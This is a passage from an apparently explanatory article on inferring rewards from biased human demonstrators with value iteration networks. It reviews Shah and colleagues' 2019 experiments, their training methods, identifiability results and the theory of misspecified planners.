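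Evans and colleagues illustrate this with someone walking to a vegetarian café past a doughnut shop. Suppose the doughnut is worth 5 and the café meal 10, and the shop is five moves away and the café eight. At the start, the doughnut counts for 5/6 = 0.83 and the meal for 10/9 = 1.11, so the person sets off for the café. When the person is one move from the shop, the doughnut counts for 5/2 = 2.5 and the meal, now four moves away, for 10/5 = 2, so the person goes in and eats the doughnut.

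That person is a naive discounter, who plans as though their later self will have the same preferences. A sophisticated discounter predicts that their preferences will change. If there is a ten-move route to the café that avoids the shop, the sophisticated person predicts that the short route would end with a doughnut (0.83), compares that with a meal at the end of the detour (10/11 = 0.91), and takes the detour. In the 2019 grids, the sophisticated demonstrator likewise takes a longer and more dangerous path to stay away from a small reward.

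Evans and colleagues put both people into one formula. Leaving out the random error in their choices, it is:

Q(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, a′, d + 1)

The extra argument d is the delay from the moment of planning, and the person always acts on the values for d = 0. The naive and sophisticated planners differ in the future action a′ they assume. The naive planner uses the action that looks best from today, at delay d + 1, while the sophisticated planner uses the action the later self will actually choose, at delay 0.

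With exponential discounting, the distinction between naive and sophisticated planning disappears, because a reward three steps later is always worth γ³ times as much. The meal is therefore better than the doughnut from every distance if γ³ is above one half, and worse from every distance if γ³ is below it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves the general result that, under exponential discounting, a policy is naive exactly when it is sophisticated, and exactly when it is optimal.

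A VIN multiplies the value map by the same kernel in every iteration, which amounts to exponential discounting. No single discount factor approximates hyperbolic discounting well. With k = 1, a factor of 0.79 matches the hyperbola at ten moves, but it gives a reward one move away a weight of 0.79 instead of 0.5. Lowering the factor to 0.5 corrects the weight at one move, but a reward ten moves away then gets a weight of about 0.001 instead of 0.09.

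Multiplying the naive planner's formula through by 1 + kd turns it into ordinary value iteration, except that the discount, (1 + kd)/(1 + k(d + 1)), depends on the delay. For k = 1, the last iteration discounts by 1/2, the one before it by 2/3, the one before that by 3/4, and so on. A network with separate weights for each iteration could therefore represent a naive discounter, but Tamar and colleagues found that version harder to train.

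The sophisticated discounter is even harder to represent. The network takes the largest value at each cell, so it selects and values an action by the same standard. The sophisticated planner must select the action by the later self's standard but value it by the present self's, which a single maximum can't do. In the doughnut example, the planner at the start must work out that the later self will choose the doughnut and then score that choice at 0.83, although the present self would have preferred the meal.

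Other designs might come closer to hyperbolic discounting. The hyperbola 1/(1 + d) is exactly the average of γᵈ over all discount factors γ between 0 and 1, so a program can approximate it by keeping several value functions with different discounts. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes a reinforcement learning agent that acts on hyperbolic discounting by learning over many horizons, but it does not try to infer anyone's reward.

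The poor fit may matter less than it seems. When Shah and colleagues trained their network on tasks with known rewards, it recovered the rewards of the two noiseless hyperbolic discounters slightly better than those of any other noiseless demonstrator, including the optimal one. The score they used depended mainly on finding the most rewarding cell, which a network can do without fitting the whole discount curve accurately.

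### Ten iterations on a 14 × 14 grid

The 2019 grids were 14 by 14 cells. Walls could fill up to half of each grid, and the demonstrator could reach all seven cells that had a non-zero reward. Shah and colleagues set K to 10.

This is a small number for the purpose. Tamar and colleagues chose K so that information about the goal could reach every cell, and they used 10 for 8 × 8 maps, 20 for 16 × 16 and 36 for 28 × 28. At the same ratio of K to map width, a 14 × 14 grid would need 17 or 18. Their agents could also move diagonally, which shortens every route. The 2019 demonstrators could not, so they would need 26 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one, even without walls.

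In exact value iteration, a reward more than ten moves away has no effect on the action chosen after ten iterations. On an empty 14 × 14 grid, 38% of pairs of cells are more than ten moves apart, and walls make routes longer. Most cells would have some reward within ten moves, but not always the best one. Suppose a reward of 3 is eight moves away and a reward of 9 is fifteen moves away. At γ = 0.9, and ignoring slips, an optimal planner heads for the 9, but a planner with ten iterations heads for the 3, as a myopic person would.

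The same problem affects the inferred reward. If the demonstrator walks past the 3, the program can't fit this behavior by raising its estimate of the 9, because that estimate doesn't affect the network's move from so far away. It would have to lower its estimate of the 3 or add a nonexistent reward along the way. The 2019 demonstrations reduced the problem because each one gave the demonstrator's policy for the whole grid, including cells close enough to the 9 for its estimated value to affect the network's move.

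The limit is also less strict for the network than for the algorithm. A kernel three cells wide includes the diagonal neighbours. If training puts weight on those, information can move one row and one column in a single iteration, which leaves only 12% of pairs of cells out of range. But the network is then planning with moves that the demonstrator can't make. The convolutional layers before the repeated part also carry information a little further.

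Shah said in his interview with Filan that his network was learning badly, so he tried to work out by hand which weights would make it plan optimally. He found that no weights would, but that some would if he added a convolutional layer to the part that computes the internal reward. He added the layer, and the trained network improved a great deal.

Filan asked why Shah had then trained the network to be optimal instead of keeping the weights he had found. As Shah remembered it, the network picked the right move with those weights but computed the wrong values. It might give the best move a value of 3.3 and the next best 3.25. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a planner choosing between those two would take the better one only 51% of the time. This doesn't matter for finding the best move, but reward inference depends on how probable each move is.

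Shah thought that the network could not compute any of the biases exactly but would get "very, very close". He first said that it could definitely express overconfidence and underconfidence, but then wasn't sure that it had enough layers even for those. He is right that networks can approximate functions they can't compute exactly, but this holds for networks that are large enough, and this one had ten iterations and shared weights. The approximation also led to a loss of reward that Shah and colleagues could measure.

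The network can also represent a bias outside the part where it naturally belongs. The layers before the repeated part can change the rewards before planning starts, so the network could imitate an underconfident person by spreading each penalty over the neighbouring cells. Either representation would work for inferring rewards, as long as the network responds to new rewards as the demonstrator would. However, inspecting the kernel is not enough to identify a person's biases.

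### False beliefs about the world

When Filan asked about false beliefs, Shah first answered that a planner can distort the true world model before planning with it. Filan doubted that people have an exact model of everything in their heads to distort, and Shah agreed. Shah also corrected what he had said about the 2019 network.

In the experiments, moves worked the same way on every map. The network learned a single distorted chance of slipping and stored it in the kernel. It never received the true chance as an input that it could distort. Shah acknowledged that the network differs in this way from a person who looks at the world and misunderstands it.

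Two people with different biases can behave identically until the chance of slipping changes. Suppose one person believes that the chance is 0.05 everywhere, and the other always believes it is a quarter of the true chance. Where the true chance is 0.2, they behave the same way, and one kernel describes them both. On a path where the true chance is 0.1 and the pit's penalty is still 10, the second person believes the chance is 0.025, so they switch to a detour once its penalty drops below 0.25. A program that still uses 0.05 would divide 0.25 by 0.05 and infer that the pit's penalty is 5 instead of 10.

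Reddy and colleagues' program learns the false belief itself. It uses the person's behaviour on tasks with known rewards to infer how they think the world responds to each action, and it can then use that belief to infer an unknown reward in the same environment. It can also help someone steer a machine they misunderstand, by inferring the result they intended and applying the control that would actually produce it. Researchers can inspect the learned belief, but it too is specific to one environment.

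The kernel can't represent beliefs about particular places. In another example from Evans and colleagues, someone takes the long way round past a closed noodle shop. They may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was shut. The second explanation depends on what the person has heard about the shop, and neither the map nor the reward contains that information. Evans and colleagues handle this by having the simulated person assign a probability to each possible state of the world and update these probabilities after each new observation. This requires the researcher to list in advance what the person might be wrong about.

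## How are the planner and the rewards fitted to demonstrations?

A value iteration network turns a map of rewards into a policy. If that policy differs from the demonstrator's, a program can reduce the difference by changing the network's weights or the rewards. Shah and colleagues built both their methods from these two kinds of change.

### The loss and three ways to reduce it

They measured the difference with the cross-entropy loss. For one cell s of one task, it is:

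L = −Σ π(a | s) log f(a | s)

Here π is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a, f is the probability that the network predicts for that action, and the sum is over the actions. The total loss adds this up over cells and tasks. If the demonstrator always moves right in some cell, predicting that move with probability 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. If the demonstrator moves right only 73% of the time and otherwise stays, the loss is smallest when the network predicts those proportions. So the network has to learn how noisy the demonstrator is, as well as which move they prefer.

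If a program has only the demonstrator's paths, not their whole policy, it can sum the loss over just the cells the demonstrator visited. Shah and colleagues say their methods are easy to modify this way.

Three operations reduce the loss by gradient descent. The world models and the demonstrator's policies stay fixed in all of them.

| Operation | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Train the planner | The rewards | The network's weights |
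| Train the rewards | The network's weights | The reward of every cell in every task |
| Train jointly | Neither | Both |

The planner is trained by ordinary machine learning, but training the rewards is less usual because it changes the network's input. Shah and colleagues compare it to feature visualisation, in which researchers keep an image classifier fixed and adjust an image until some part of the classifier responds strongly. Here, the program adjusts the reward instead of an image, until the network produces the demonstrator's policy.

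### How one move changes the inferred rewards

Take the corridor of five cells again, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and γ is 0.9. Suppose the program has the correct planner, runs a single iteration, and starts by guessing that every reward is zero. It then sees the demonstrator move right from cell 4. Writing r₃, r₄ and r₅ for the guessed rewards of the last three cells, the planner's values in cell 4 are:

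Q(right) = 1.18 r₄ + 0.72 r₅

Q(left) = 1.18 r₄ + 0.72 r₃

Q(stay) = 1.9 r₄

The 0.72 is 0.9 × 0.8, the discounted chance of reaching the next cell. The 1.18 is the reward for being in cell 4 now, plus 0.9 × 0.2 for the chance of still being there after a failed move.

With every reward at zero, the three values are equal and the network gives each action a probability of one third. The derivative of the loss with respect to each value is the predicted probability minus the observed one: −2/3 for moving right, and +1/3 for each of the others. To find the derivative for a reward, the program multiplies these numbers by that reward's coefficients and adds up the results:

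- Cell 5: −2/3 × 0.72 = −0.48
- Cell 3: 1/3 × 0.72 = 0.24
- Cell 4: −2/3 × 1.18 + 1/3 × 1.18 + 1/3 × 1.9 = 0.24

Gradient descent moves each reward in the opposite direction to its derivative. With a step size of 1, the reward of cell 5 rises to 0.48 and those of cells 3 and 4 fall to −0.24. The predicted probability of moving right rises from 33% to 46%. Cell 5's reward rises because the demonstrator headed for it, while cell 4's falls because the demonstrator could have stayed there and didn't. The three changes sum to zero because adding the same amount to every cell's reward would not change the policy.

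A planner with more iterations can assign credit to cells further away. If the demonstrator now moves right from cell 3, a planner with two iterations computes the value of that move by assuming they continue to cell 5, since that is now the best move from cell 4. The value therefore depends on the reward of cell 5, with a coefficient of 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52.

This works only if the correct continuation already looks best under the current reward estimate, because the maximum step passes the gradient only through the action that currently looks best. Suppose the estimate were a reward of 1 for cell 4 and zero elsewhere. The planner would then predict that the demonstrator stops in cell 4, and observing a move right from cell 3 would not change the estimated reward of cell 5. *Rover-IRL* (Pflueger, Agha and Sukhatme, 2019), a study of route planning for Mars rovers, identified this as a weakness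 of the VIN.

Their remedy is to replace the maximum with an average over all actions, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities. With the same bad guess, a small increase in the reward of cell 5 would raise the value of cell 4 by about 0.11 times as much, so the program could start to correct the guess. On 32 × 32 grids, this change raised the network's accuracy in predicting demonstrated moves from about 70–75% to 89%. Shah and colleagues kept the ordinary maximum in their VIN. They had the demonstrator's move in every cell, which helped because the move from cell 4 is direct evidence about cell 5.

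### The known-reward method

Shah and colleagues' first algorithm needs some tasks in which the program knows the demonstrator's rewards. It has two lines:

1. Train the planner on the tasks with known rewards.
2. Freeze the planner, train the rewards of the remaining tasks, and return them.

At the pit with the known penalty of 10, gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network plans as if the chance of slipping were 0.05. The weights are then frozen. At a pit whose penalty is unknown, the demonstrator switches at 1, so the program raises the inferred penalty until the network also switches at 1, which happens at a penalty of 20.

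Because the planner is frozen, the inferred rewards compensate for any error left in it. If the first line had ended with a belief of 0.06 instead of 0.05, the second would give an inferred penalty of about 17. The program can't detect this error from the new tasks, because a penalty of 17 fits them perfectly well.

### The optimal-start method

The second algorithm has no known rewards, and relies on the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal:

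1. Generate random maps and rewards.
2. Compute the optimal policies for them by value iteration.
3. Train the planner to copy those policies.
4. Keep this planner fixed and train a first set of rewards on the real demonstrations.
5. Starting from this planner and these rewards, train both jointly on the real demonstrations.
6. Return the rewards.

The program runs the first three lines before it receives any demonstrations. Stopping after line 4 would amount to assuming that the demonstrator is optimal, so only line 5 can learn a bias. Line 6 discards the learned planner because a machine built to help should pursue the inferred rewards without repeating the demonstrator's mistakes.

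With a single pit, line 5 would change nothing. Line 4 infers the penalty of 2.5, and an optimal planner with that penalty fits the behaviour perfectly. The loss is already at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the program keeps the wrong penalty.

Line 5 can help when no reward makes the behaviour look optimal. For example, the overconfident person in the corridor believes that moves succeed with probability 0.95. They will turn down any sure reward below 8.55 with two steps left in cell 4, and any below 7.31 with three steps left in cell 3. If the program is given the sure rewards, explaining the first limit with an optimal planner requires a reward of 11.9 in cell 5, while explaining the second requires 14.1. Only the demonstrator's actual belief, together with the true reward of 10, fits both limits. In the 2019 experiments the program was given none of the rewards, so it had more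 freedom to explain a mistake by changing the reward of some other cell.

### Joint and alternating training

Line 5 could instead alternate between training the planner for a while with the rewards fixed and training the rewards with the planner fixed. Shah and colleagues also tried this, and called it coordinate ascent.

The corridor shows why alternating can be slow. An optimal planner multiplies the value of the next cell by 0.72, and the overconfident demonstrator multiplies it by 0.855. With the multiplier fixed at 0.72, the reward for cell 5 that best fits the two limits by squared error is 12.6, a compromise between 11.9 and 14.1. With the reward fixed at 12.6, the best multiplier is only 0.734, because the inflated reward already accounts for most of the bias. After ten rounds, the multiplier still has about a third of its original error.

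Joint training can lower the reward and raise the multiplier in the same step. It may not be faster, because plain gradient descent is also slow when two quantities can compensate for each other. In the experiments, joint training did slightly better on average, but alternating training did better for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters.

A good initialization mattered much more than the choice of training method. Without one, joint training achieved the same 2.6% of the maximum reward for all twelve simulated demonstrators. The identical scores suggest that training hardly changed which cells had the highest inferred rewards and fit the demonstrations almost entirely by adjusting the planner.

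### Initialisation as a way of saying "close to optimal"

Shah and colleagues describe starting from an optimal planner as a form of regularisation, which means steering a program towards some solutions and away from others. But the loss has no term that favours optimal planners, so the network stays near the optimal planner only because gradient descent starts there and eventually stops.

The step size and the length of training determine how near the planner stays to its starting point, as Filan pointed out in his interview with Shah. Suppose one weight represents the believed chance of slipping. It starts at the true value of 0.2, and the demonstrations fit best at 0.05. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the belief is 0.10 after ten steps and 0.051 after fifty. With steps twice as large, it is 0.066 after ten. The same demonstrations can therefore lead to noticeably different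 estimates of how biased someone is, depending on settings that programmers usually choose for other reasons.

Filan suggested a penalty on the distance from the optimal weights instead. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, studied a penalty of this kind:

(α/2) Σ (w − w⁰)²

The sum is over the network's weights, w⁰ is the starting value of each weight, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a simplified case, the best solution is a weighted average of the starting weights and the weights that fit the data best. If the penalty and the data have equal influence in the slipping example, the belief settles at 0.125, no matter how long training lasts.

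Shah told Filan that initialisation was the first approach he had thought of. He didn't think he had ever considered the penalty, but said it seemed better because it would be easier to control. He was less keen on a fully Bayesian method, which would require someone to design a space of hypotheses about planners. Filan replied that regularisation is implicitly Bayesian anyway. The penalty is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior over the weights, centred on the optimal planner.

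This penalty would also distinguish the true planner from its sign-flipped version, since a weight that starts at 0.72 would have to move to −0.72. Shah and colleagues instead used weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, which is the same for both planners. They set it to a low strength of 0.0001. Weight decay draws the weights towards zero, and a network whose weights are all zero ignores the reward.

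Li and colleagues found that this difference matters for image classifiers. They took networks trained on one large collection of images and retrained them on smaller ones. Compared with weight decay, the penalty on distance raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds. It also reduced forgetting. After retraining on indoor scenes, accuracy on the original images fell by 5.3 percentage points with the penalty on distance and by 24.1 with weight decay. In the optimal-start method, the network first learns to plan optimally, so the penalty might keep it from forgetting how to plan while it learns someone's mistakes.

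Planners differ from image classifiers, though, and two planners with similar weights can behave quite differently. Raising the multiplier in the corridor from 0.72 to 0.75 changes it by only 4%, but makes a reward ten cells away count for 50% more. Penalizing the difference between the network's policies and the optimal ones on simulated maps would capture the meaning of "close to optimal" better.

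### Why several rewards can fit one policy

Even a perfect planner may not be enough to identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a demonstrator who follows a version of the Boltzmann rule that allows for their own future noise. The observer knows the planner, the world model and the exact policy. They prove that the observer can still choose any number v(s) for the value of each state and find a reward that produces the policy. With β = 1, that reward is:

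r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

In the corridor, suppose we raise v by 10 in cell 4 only. Every action taken in cell 4 now gets 10 more reward, and any action that might lead there loses 9 times the chance of arriving. Someone in cell 3 who moves right gets 7.2 less reward for the move but can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 more afterwards, so the two changes cancel. In cell 4, all the actions become better by the same amount, so the demonstrator's choices don't change there either. Researchers call such a change potential shaping.

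Counting unknowns gives the same result. A 14 × 14 grid without walls has 196 cells with five actions each, so there are 980 unknown rewards. The policy has only four independent probabilities per cell, or 784 in total, which leaves 196 degrees of freedom.

Shah and colleagues assumed that the reward depends only on the cell, which reduces the unknowns to 196. This rules out the example above, where different moves from the same cell have different rewards. If the planner is exact and the demonstrator is noisy and can always stay put in a connected grid, the only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every reward.

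A demonstrator without noise reveals much less about the rewards. Their policy shows which action is best in each cell but not how much better it is, so a reward of 10 in cell 5 and a reward of 12 can produce the same moves. The loss can also keep falling as the rewards grow. After the single update in the corridor, doubling all three rewards would raise the predicted probability of moving right from 46% to 59%, and doubling them again would raise it further. With no penalty on their size, the rewards could keep growing until training stopped. Larger rewards do no harm in themselves, but errors in their relative sizes can send a machine to the wrong cell.

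One solution is to watch the demonstrator pursue the same reward in different circumstances. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the demonstrator in two environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant if the two differ enough. The 2019 methods could not use this result because each grid had its own rewards and the program received each grid only once.

Learning a person's bias doesn't remove the ambiguity when rewards can depend on actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that the policy of a noisy sophisticated discounter also determines the reward only up to a form of potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for Boltzmann-like demonstrators to continuous states and actions, and adds that the policy gives no information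 about the reward in situations that never arise.

### Fixing the planner and learning only the reward

Pflueger and colleagues instead fixed the VIN's kernels so that the planning steps matched a rover's available moves. They trained only the layers that compute the reward map from an orbital image and a goal position. The loss was again the cross-entropy, summed over the cells on each demonstrated path.

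The aim was a reward map that engineers could read and pass on to other software. With fixed kernels, the VIN's internal map has to work as an ordinary reward. A rover could then use the resulting values for long-range planning and rely on its own cameras and an expert-designed planner for nearby terrain.

The demonstrations came from a planning tool for Jezero crater, then a candidate landing site for the Mars 2020 rover. The tool estimates travel times from rules written by expert rover drivers. With 9,010 patches of terrain, each 64 metres square, and 150 iterations of planning, the network predicted about 75% of the tool's moves on new patches. Pflueger and colleagues think this may be near the upper limit for accuracy, since two almost identical paths can differ in many moves.

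Shah and colleagues use one planner for all maps but infer a separate list of rewards for each, so the rewards inferred for one map can't be used to predict those of another. Pflueger and colleagues instead use one rule for turning terrain into rewards on every map, so they can estimate rewards for ground that no demonstrator has crossed.

Their network cannot learn a planning bias, however, because its planning steps have no trainable weights. If its kernels contained the true chance of slipping, it would infer from the demonstrator at the pit that pits carry a penalty of 2.5, and would apply that penalty to every pit.

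In a few places, the rover network's routes looked better than the demonstrations. In one, the network's route crossed a smoother area to avoid a group of rocks, while the tool's route went straight ahead. Pflueger and colleagues suggest that the tool's terrain labels were too coarse to show the rocks. A network trained on thousands of images can correct occasional errors like this one, but if the tool had underestimated the danger of rocks everywhere, the network would have learned to underestimate it too.

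## When does a learned planner beat a wrongly assumed one?

Shah and colleagues tested both of their methods on simulated demonstrators, whose true rewards they knew. They hypothesized that a planner trained on the demonstrator would recover those rewards better than one that wrongly assumed the demonstrator was optimal or Boltzmann-rational. On average, it did. But much of the improvement came from learning whether the demonstrator was noisy, which is easy to find out in other ways. Most of the rest came from two of the twelve demonstrators.

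### Twelve demonstrators on random grids

Six of the twelve demonstrators made no random errors. One was optimal, and the others were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner, an overconfident planner and an underconfident planner. The other six were noisy versions of these. For example, a noisy overconfident demonstrator works out the value of each move using the wrong chance of slipping, then follows the Boltzmann rule with those values. The noisy version of the optimal demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, so two of the twelve had no systematic bias.

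Each random 14 × 14 grid had seven cells with positive or negative rewards. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) later re-ran the benchmark in *Supervised Reward Inference* and listed some settings that the 2019 paper leaves out. The demonstrator starts at the centre of the grid and can move in four directions or stay put. Moves go wrong with probability 0.2, every action except staying put reduces the reward by 0.01, and the discount factor is 0.95.

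The programs received 8,000 demonstrations, each the demonstrator's full policy for one grid. The known-reward method also received the true rewards for 7,000 of these grids and inferred the rewards of the other 1,000. The optimal-start method received no true rewards, but it first trained its network on 7,000 simulated optimal policies, so it learned from 15,000 policies in total. Shah and colleagues repeated everything ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

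### A score that depends mostly on one cell

The score for an inferred reward function was the true reward that the best possible plan for it would earn, divided by the most true reward that any plan could earn. The learned planner was not used to compute the best plan.

A demonstrator collects a cell's reward at every step spent there, so the best plan is usually to walk to the most rewarding cell and stay. Suppose the most rewarding cell gives 9 per step and is eight moves from the start, and another cell gives 3 and is four moves away. With a discount factor of 0.95, and ignoring slips and the small penalty for moving, going to the first cell and staying forever earns 9 × 0.95⁸ / 0.05 = 119, while doing the same at the second earns 3 × 0.95⁴ / 0.05 = 49.

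Suppose a program infers rewards of 2 and 1.5 for these cells. It has the ratio badly wrong, but the best plan for its rewards still goes to the right cell, so it scores 100%. If it had inferred 2 and 1.7, the plan would go to the nearer cell and score 41%. Shah told Filan that the measure is stringent in some ways and not in others. The other cells matter a little, since a good plan can pick up a small reward on the way, but finding the highest reward matters most.

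This makes the score insensitive to the kind of mistake the demonstrator makes at the pit. An observer who infers a pit penalty of 2.5 instead of 10 takes the shortcut when the detour would have been better, and loses 1 on average. If the route leads to a cell worth 119 in total, the score falls by less than 1%, so a learned planner that corrected this error would barely improve the score.

### Why the assumed planners were also networks

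An engineer who assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational doesn't need a neural network, because value iteration can compute the policy exactly. But exact value iteration and a learned VIN would differ in how accurately they plan as well as in how they model the person's bias. The VIN might do worse because it plans inaccurately, even if it had learned the bias well.

Shah and colleagues therefore used a VIN for the assumed planners too. For the Boltzmann assumption, they simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, trained a VIN to copy them, froze it, and used it to infer rewards from the actual demonstrator's behaviour. They did the same with simulated optimal demonstrators. All the planners then had the same architecture and differed in whose behaviour they were trained to copy.

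Shah credited this style of experiment to Anca Dragan, one of his advisers and a co-author. Most machine-learning experiments are designed to show that a new method beats the old ones, whereas Dragan prefers controlled experiments that test a hypothesis. The drawback is that the assumed planners in this comparison are weaker than the ones an engineer would use. With exact planning, the same inference recovers 98.1% of the reward from the optimal demonstrator, compared with 87.3% for the VIN trained on optimal behaviour.

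### The results

The table gives the percent of maximum reward for each demonstrator. The optimal-start column is for joint training of the planner and rewards.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Known-reward | Optimal-start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Sophisticated discounter | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
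| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| *Average without noise* | 86.6 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Noisy optimal (Boltzmann) | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy naive discounter | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Noisy sophisticated discounter | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
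| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| *Average with noise* | 47.4 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 85.8 |
| *Average of all twelve* | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Most of the individual scores have a margin of between 1 and 3 points, so small differences within a row mean little.

In the last line of the table, both ways of learning the planner beat both assumptions. Assuming an optimal demonstrator works well when there is no noise but badly when there is. The Boltzmann assumption does better than this for every noisy demonstrator and worse for every noiseless one.

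### How much of the gain comes from learning a bias?

Without noise, the known-reward method and the assumption of optimality both average 86.6%. Learning the planner added between 4 and 5 points for each of the two hyperbolic discounters, but lost about as many points in total across the other four as it gained on those two.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who makes no random errors usually still reaches the best cell. An overconfident demonstrator takes a risky route and an underconfident one takes a roundabout route, but both end at the same cell. A program that assumes they are optimal can therefore find the cell that matters most for the score, even if it is wrong about the penalties along the way. This experiment was not well suited to showing the benefit of learning these two biases.

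With noise, the known-reward method averages 92.5%, compared with 84.8% for the Boltzmann assumption. The differences across the six noisy demonstrators sum to 46.0 points, with 21.2 from the naive discounter and 24.3 from the sophisticated one. The other four add only half a point in total, because a gain of 4.8 for the myopic demonstrator and a loss of 4.9 for the overconfident one roughly cancel.

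An observer who picked the better of the two assumptions for each demonstrator would assume optimality for the first six and the Boltzmann rule for the last six, and would average 85.7%. Picking correctly is easy in this experiment because the programs saw the whole policy. A noisy demonstrator gives every action some probability, while a noiseless one never takes most of the available actions. The choice would be harder with only a few recorded paths, but a person who sometimes turns back for no reason is probably noisy.

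The known-reward method scores 3.8 points higher than the observer who picks the better assumption, and the optimal-start method scores 0.7 points higher. The two noisy discounters again account for nearly all of the 3.8-point gain. On the other ten demonstrators, the known-reward method averages 87.7% and the observer averages 87.6%.

In the optimal-start method, the network is an optimal planner before joint training, so its scores at that point are those in the "assumed optimal" column. Joint training raises the average score from 67.0% to 86.4%, but the average for the noiseless demonstrators rises only from 86.6% to 87.0%. Most of the improvement comes from two noisy demonstrators, the Boltzmann-rational one (from 8.5% to 91.3%) and the overconfident one (from 7.0% to 86.3%). The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has no bias to learn, so in that case the network must have learned about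 the noise.

A method that learns the noise without being told about it still has some value. Shah and colleagues say their methods tend to match the better of the two assumptions, and a program that does this automatically is more robust than one that relies on a programmer's choice. But that is a weaker claim than their original hypothesis, which was about systematic bias.

The discounters are the best evidence for the stronger claim. The network scored 98.5% and 98.8% for them, the highest scores in the table, even though neither assumption describes their behaviour. However, it needed their true rewards on 7,000 grids. The optimal-start method, which had no true rewards, scored 75.8% for the noisy naive discounter, slightly below the Boltzmann assumption's 77.3%. With alternating training, the method scored 82.5%.

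Shah had expected known rewards to help a lot, and told Filan he was surprised by how little they helped on average. Excluding the two noisy discounters, the optimal-start method did slightly better than the known-reward method (88.4% against 87.7%). Shah and colleagues think this is because the known-reward method doesn't start with a network that can already plan. Most of their demonstrators were close to optimal, so an optimal planner was a good starting guess. Training on almost twice as many policies may also have helped the optimal-start network.

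### When a wrong assumption still gives the right answer

The theoretical results in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), published three years later, explain part of this pattern. They show when an observer can assume the wrong planner and still infer a useful reward. In the paper's setting, the observer sees a policy and looks for a reward that would lead the assumed planner to produce exactly that policy. The assumption is safe if every reward found this way has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

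They prove that the Boltzmann assumption is safe in this sense exactly when the demonstrator gives every action some probability and, in every state s, satisfies:

argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q*(s, a)

Here Q* is the value of an action under the true reward, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. The left side is the set of actions the demonstrator takes most often, and the right side is the set of best actions. So the demonstrator can make any kind of mistake, in any proportion, as long as they take the best action more often than any worse one.

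With β = 1, an observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule can take the logarithm of each action's probability as that action's value, and some reward function always produces those values. The action with the highest value is then the one the demonstrator takes most often. A machine that maximises the inferred reward will therefore do whatever the demonstrator usually does, so it will avoid their occasional mistakes but repeat their habitual ones.

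For example, suppose someone chooses among three routes with rewards of −1, −2 and −5, and takes them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. The Boltzmann rule would never produce these proportions, since the worst route is more popular than the middle one. An observer who assumes the rule still correctly infers that the first route is best, but wrongly infers that the third is better than the second, which would matter if the first were closed.

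An observer who needs the whole ranking of policies to be right, not just the best one, has much less room for error. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann assumption then tolerates only a wrong value of β. Doubling β halves all the inferred rewards, which changes no decisions.

The demonstrator at the pit fails the condition. When the detour's penalty is 1, the detour is better, but the demonstrator would still usually take the shortcut with noise added. An observer using the Boltzmann rule would conclude that the shortcut is better. If the penalty were 0.4 or 3, the demonstrator would usually choose the better route, so the observer would identify it correctly. The bias harms the inference only when it changes the demonstrator's most common choice, which happens here when the penalty is between 0.5 and 2.

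Wrongly assuming that a demonstrator is optimal is never safe. An observer who does so treats every action the demonstrator takes as one of the best available. If the demonstrator takes each action at least occasionally, the observer has to conclude that all of them are equally good, which a reward of zero everywhere would explain perfectly.

### How well the theory fits the experiment

This is probably close to what happened with the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, for whom assuming optimality recovered only 8.5% of the reward. A network trained on optimal policies has learned to divide its probability between actions only when they are equally good. To match a demonstrator who moves right 73% of the time, the program has to find rewards that wrongly make the other actions almost as good as moving right. The theory doesn't explain why the same assumption recovered 86.7% from the noisy underconfident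 demonstrator. That result is an exception to Shah and colleagues' claim that assuming optimality does badly when the demonstrator has any noise.

The results for the Boltzmann assumption also fit reasonably well in the noisy half of the table. The assumption recovered more than 90% from the Boltzmann-rational, myopic and underconfident demonstrators. It did worst on the hyperbolic discounters, who can fail the condition near a small reward, as in the doughnut example.

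The theory and the experiment seem to disagree on the noiseless half. An optimal demonstrator always takes a best action, yet the Boltzmann assumption recovered only 73.9% from this demonstrator, 13 points less than the optimality assumption did. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a demonstrator who never takes some actions, but Skalse and Abate expect that a sensible program would treat those actions as very rare and still find the right optimal policy.

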